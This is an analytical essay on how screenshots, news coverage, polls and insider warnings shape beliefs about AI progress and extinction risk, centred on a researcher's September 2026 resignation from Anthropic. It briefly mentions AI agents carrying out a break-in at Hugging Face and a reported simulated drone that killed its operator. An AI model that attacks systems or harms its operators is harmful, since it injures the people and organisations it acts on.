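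Critics will never run out of absurd chatbot answers to post. If people ask a chatbot 100 million questions a day and one answer in 10,000 is badly wrong, it produces 10,000 bad answers daily. A tenfold improvement would leave 1,000, still far more than a column or viral thread needs, so readers would see the same flow of screenshots. A screenshot is good evidence that people should check the model's answers, but readers can learn very little from it about whether models are improving.

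Bowman's argument against underclaiming applies to such lists as well as to the academic citations he studied. He feared that playing down progress would damage critics' credibility, and he warned that it makes it harder for society to prepare for more powerful systems. One can accept this without believing such systems are close. A writer who cites a failure needs to name the model, its settings and the date of the test, so that readers can judge whether the result still applies.

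Some critics give no examples and simply deny that AI has a given ability. A September 2026 column, TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, asserts that AI cannot reason and has no memory. The first claim depends on how reasoning is defined, and the columnist does not count what the industry calls reasoning. The second is out of date for many products, because a harness can store a model's notes, as in the ARC-AGI-3 tests. The columnist has a stronger case in calling the break-in at Hugging Face extremely bad even if the agents had no minds.

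### How single cases change beliefs

Communication researchers call the effect of such examples exemplification. Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius did much of the early work, studying news reports that combine general facts about an issue with descriptions of individual cases.

In a 1994 experiment, Rhonda Gibson and Zillmann gave people different versions of a magazine report on carjacking. All versions contained the same general information about how carjackings end, but some described victims who escaped nearly unharmed and others described victims who died. People who read about deaths gave higher estimates of how many carjackings are fatal. Giving the true proportions as exact figures rather than in vague words made little difference.

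Brosius and Anke Bathelt found something similar in the same year with radio reports. Their reports included how many people held an opinion, followed by recorded statements from individuals. When most of the individuals contradicted the reported majority, listeners tended to judge public opinion by the individual statements. These statements had less effect on listeners' own opinions.

A common explanation is that people judge how frequent something is by how easily they can recall a case, and a person's death is easier to recall than a percentage. But when Zebregs and colleagues did a 2015 meta-analysis of 15 studies comparing statistical messages with stories, statistics had the larger effect on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had the larger effect on what people intended to do. Single cases seem to be most misleading when a report also gives a statistic that points the other way, such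 as a low success rate alongside one spectacular hack.

None of these experiments was about AI, but *Human Learning about AI*, by Dreyfuss and Raux, tested how people react to examples of AI performance. In their laboratory experiments, participants treated an AI's failure at a task that people find easy, or its success at one that people find hard, as strong evidence of its general ability. This is a sensible way to judge a person, because someone who can prove a theorem can almost certainly count the letters in a word. But AI systems can do the hard task and fail the easy one, so the same inference leads people to overestimate or underestimate them.

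Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parents advice. They showed potential users unhelpful answers, some closer than others to what a person might have said. The answers were equally uninformative about the chatbot's quality, but the less humanlike ones reduced people's trust in it and their later use of it. The experiment is close to a test of a viral screenshot's effect, and it suggests that a strange mistake damages a system's reputation more than an equally bad ordinary one.

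In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 judgements in which people saw a model get one question right or wrong and predicted how it would do on another. The predictions followed consistent patterns that the models' actual performance did not match. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made them too confident. The models tested are now old, but the problem could get worse as models' successes become more impressive.

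### What news organisations select

Journalists choose from the examples that companies, critics and researchers offer them. A 2018 study of 760 British news articles on AI by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford found that nearly 60 per cent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied a decade of articles in American newspapers and found that journalists mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks, but were more specific when they wrote about risks.

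The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought a great deal more coverage. Pedersen (2024), in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, collected every article that mentioned ChatGPT in the Canadian *Globe and Mail* and in *The Economist* up to 20 May 2023. She then kept the 55 that had something to do with education and counted four themes:

| Theme | Globe and Mail (44 articles) | Economist (11 articles) |
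|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming capabilities | 19 | 8 |
| Job losses | 14 | 4 |
| AI described as if it were human | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerability, fear and existential risk | 17 | 2 |

In this sample, capability appeared in 49 per cent of the articles and fear in 35 per cent. An article could contain both, and Pedersen regards awe and dread as two sides of AI hype. Her figures cannot show how common each theme was in the press generally, because she covered two publications, kept only articles connected with education, and identified the themes after reading the articles. They also stop three years before the coverage of September 2026.

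### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, argues that emphasising extreme outcomes, good or bad, obscures smaller problems that already affect people. In an essay in Prospect, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that governments that regulate "a future fantasy" will overlook where power lies.

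Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

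The result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that readers have a fixed amount of worry and extinction stories use it up. It does not test Stilgoe's version. A parliament has limited time and a newspaper has one front page, so extinction could displace other subjects in both even if readers still worry about everything. A few headlines in a survey are also much less exposure than several weeks of news.

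### September 2026

Those weeks of news began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on the early stages of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his most quoted claim, that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. He added that this was not a marketing stunt.

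Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right about what staff believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that senior employees at AI developers were generally the most concerned, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

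These warnings were about future systems. Hubinger wrote that present models posed little risk and that he was worried about a superintelligence that might arise when AI improves itself. Coxon said on CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Much of the coverage left out this distinction. In *Scoop*, an interview with Coxon for Axios, Mills (2026) concluded that he was one of several people warning that what they had *seen* could end humanity. Her headline called him a whistleblower, although he told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors.

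Hubinger's number also spread without its context. It was his personal estimate, and he published no calculation with it. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." *Prospect* cites the exchange as an example of journalists letting people from the industry set the terms of debate. In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender complains that newsrooms treat insiders as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box".

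The posts by Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are good evidence of what some people at Anthropic think, but three people who chose to post cannot show how many of their colleagues agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best broader survey, though it is older. It covered 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, many of them outside the leading companies. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least 10 per cent. Hubinger's estimate is therefore fairly common in the field, though his ten-year deadline is shorter than most of those questions implied. Only about one in seven of the researchers invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. Even a perfect survey would measure only what researchers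 believe, which is some evidence of danger but cannot replace an argument that others can check.

### What the polls asked

Three polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI might end humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the third, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* carries a news agency report with more detail on that poll's 1,202 respondents.

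| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, 24 to 27 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

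The questions set very different thresholds, so the totals of 27, 63 and 73 per cent are not evidence that fear nearly tripled between June and late September. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably call it unlikely, call it a moderate risk and be very concerned about it at the same time.

Headlines then strengthened the claim again. Politico, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, summarised the poll as finding that 63 per cent of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That is a fair summary if a moderate risk counts as "could". The Common Dreams headline changed belief in a risk into fear, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further. Only 37 per cent had called the risk significant or destruction almost certain, and people can see a risk without being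 terrified of it.

Jain's headline errs in the opposite direction. In his poll, 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. They made up about 93 per cent of those who thought extinction likely. But voters could name only two issues, so someone who chose the cost of living and health care may still care about AI.

When a poll lets people select several feelings, journalists can choose which result to emphasise. In spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens which of several words described how they felt "about advances in artificial intelligence (AI)", and told them to select all that applied. Of these, 54 per cent chose cautious, 47 per cent concerned and 38 per cent sceptical. The groups overlap, so a journalist could truthfully write "half of Americans are concerned about AI" or lead with the larger number who chose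 the milder word, cautious.

Measuring whether September changed people's minds requires asking the same question before and after. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of 1,277 adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Quinnipiac also repeated a question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent expected more harm in March and 53 per cent in late September.

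So the biggest AI news story of the year had little visible effect on general attitudes. It could still have had a large effect on fear of extinction, since Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without changing other worries. The size of that effect is unknown without a repeated survey question about extinction.

General attitudes had been steady earlier in the year too. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys of mostly the same people, one in February and March and the other in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years went from 42 to 39 per cent, which is within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent, too large a change to put down to chance. Direct experience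 of AI may also affect attitudes. In the second survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative impact, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users, though people who dislike AI are also less likely to use it.

Answers to policy questions were more consistent. In September, 55 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent that it would be bad. Politico's poll found 48 per cent for a pause and 31 per cent against, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. "Slow", "pause" and "stop" are different policies, and a campaigner can make public support look larger or smaller by choosing among them.

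### The sales-pitch charge

Many critics saw the September warnings as marketing. Serazio (2026), a communication scholar at Boston College, makes the fullest case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' share sales. At a briefing by SMC Spain, the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras said that describing AI as humanlike makes it seem more powerful to investors and customers than it is.

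Serazio himself accepts that the risks can be real and that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". The motive matters only to how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. Insiders would issue a warning 80 per cent of the time if it is real and, because warnings help sales, 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. After hearing a warning, the listener should raise the estimate to

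(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 9.5 per cent

If insiders would warn 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. A sales motive can therefore make a warning useless as evidence, but the warning is a reason to feel safer only if companies warn more often when there is no danger.

The charge also needs evidence that warnings are profitable. Serazio weakens his case by saying that warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", because then no sacrifice by the person giving the warning could count against the charge. A testable version would predict that warnings raise sales or share prices, and that companies stop giving them when doing so costs them money.

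Coxon's finances give little support to the charge. He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any shares, and told Mills that he had nothing more to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in the industry, but he accused OpenAI of recklessness in the same post. A resignation that tens of millions of people read about can also bring attention or influence. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his claims were correct.

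The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share sale in 2026, mainly because of growing concerns about safety. Kommersant's *Politico* also reports the decision. Delaying a sale worth at least $60 billion would be odd if the talk of safety were marketing. But Globes notes that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway, in which case safety was a flattering explanation. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development while his company continued to prepare its own share sale.

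The public has also been hard to win over. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in executives at AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Judging by these figures, frightening people seems a risky way to gain their support. The poll doesn't refute Serazio, though, because investors and business customers may react quite differently from the public.

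### Sceptics have interests too

Motives can't settle the argument, partly because everyone has some, and having them doesn't make anyone wrong. AISLE, whose small models became the favourite counter-example to Claude Mythos Preview, sells a competing system. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), which accuses Coxon and Hubinger of criti-hype, first appeared on the website of Pull The Plug, a group that campaigns against AI's harms. Senén Barro, who told the SMC Spain briefing that there was no basis for claiming that extinction was near, also complained that governments had neglected public funding for research like his.

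Jones is right that Coxon's post gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone, and that journalists should have asked. He is less careful with the evidence for his own side. He writes that there is no evidence at all that AI is improving itself. Anthropic's August risk assessment had already reported "early signs of potential acceleration", and METR published its estimate of the speed-up eight days after his essay appeared on his blog. Acceleration falls well short of a runaway loop, but it is some evidence of self-improvement. Jones also misreported Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" as 10 per cent.

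A broader objection is that insiders are poor judges whatever their motives. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most of their predictions have failed and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Insiders have something to lose if they decide their work is worthless, but they also see unreleased models and internal results that nobody else can. Outsiders' forecasts have been poor too, including those of the superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

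Other critics question the examples behind the warnings. In *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a reader Q&A from Formosa Deportiva, a journalist says that a number of industry warnings seem to rest on "a limited number of incidents with cherrypicked details". This is a fair complaint about how common such incidents are, but it does not show that they didn't happen. The Hugging Face attack is well documented, unlike the story of the simulated drone that killed its operator.

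Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that when companies warn that their own technology could be catastrophic, the public that pays for it should demand more than promises of economic growth. This conclusion does not depend on whether the companies are sincere. A company that believes its warning should be willing to show the evidence, and the demand would be awkward for one that is only advertising.
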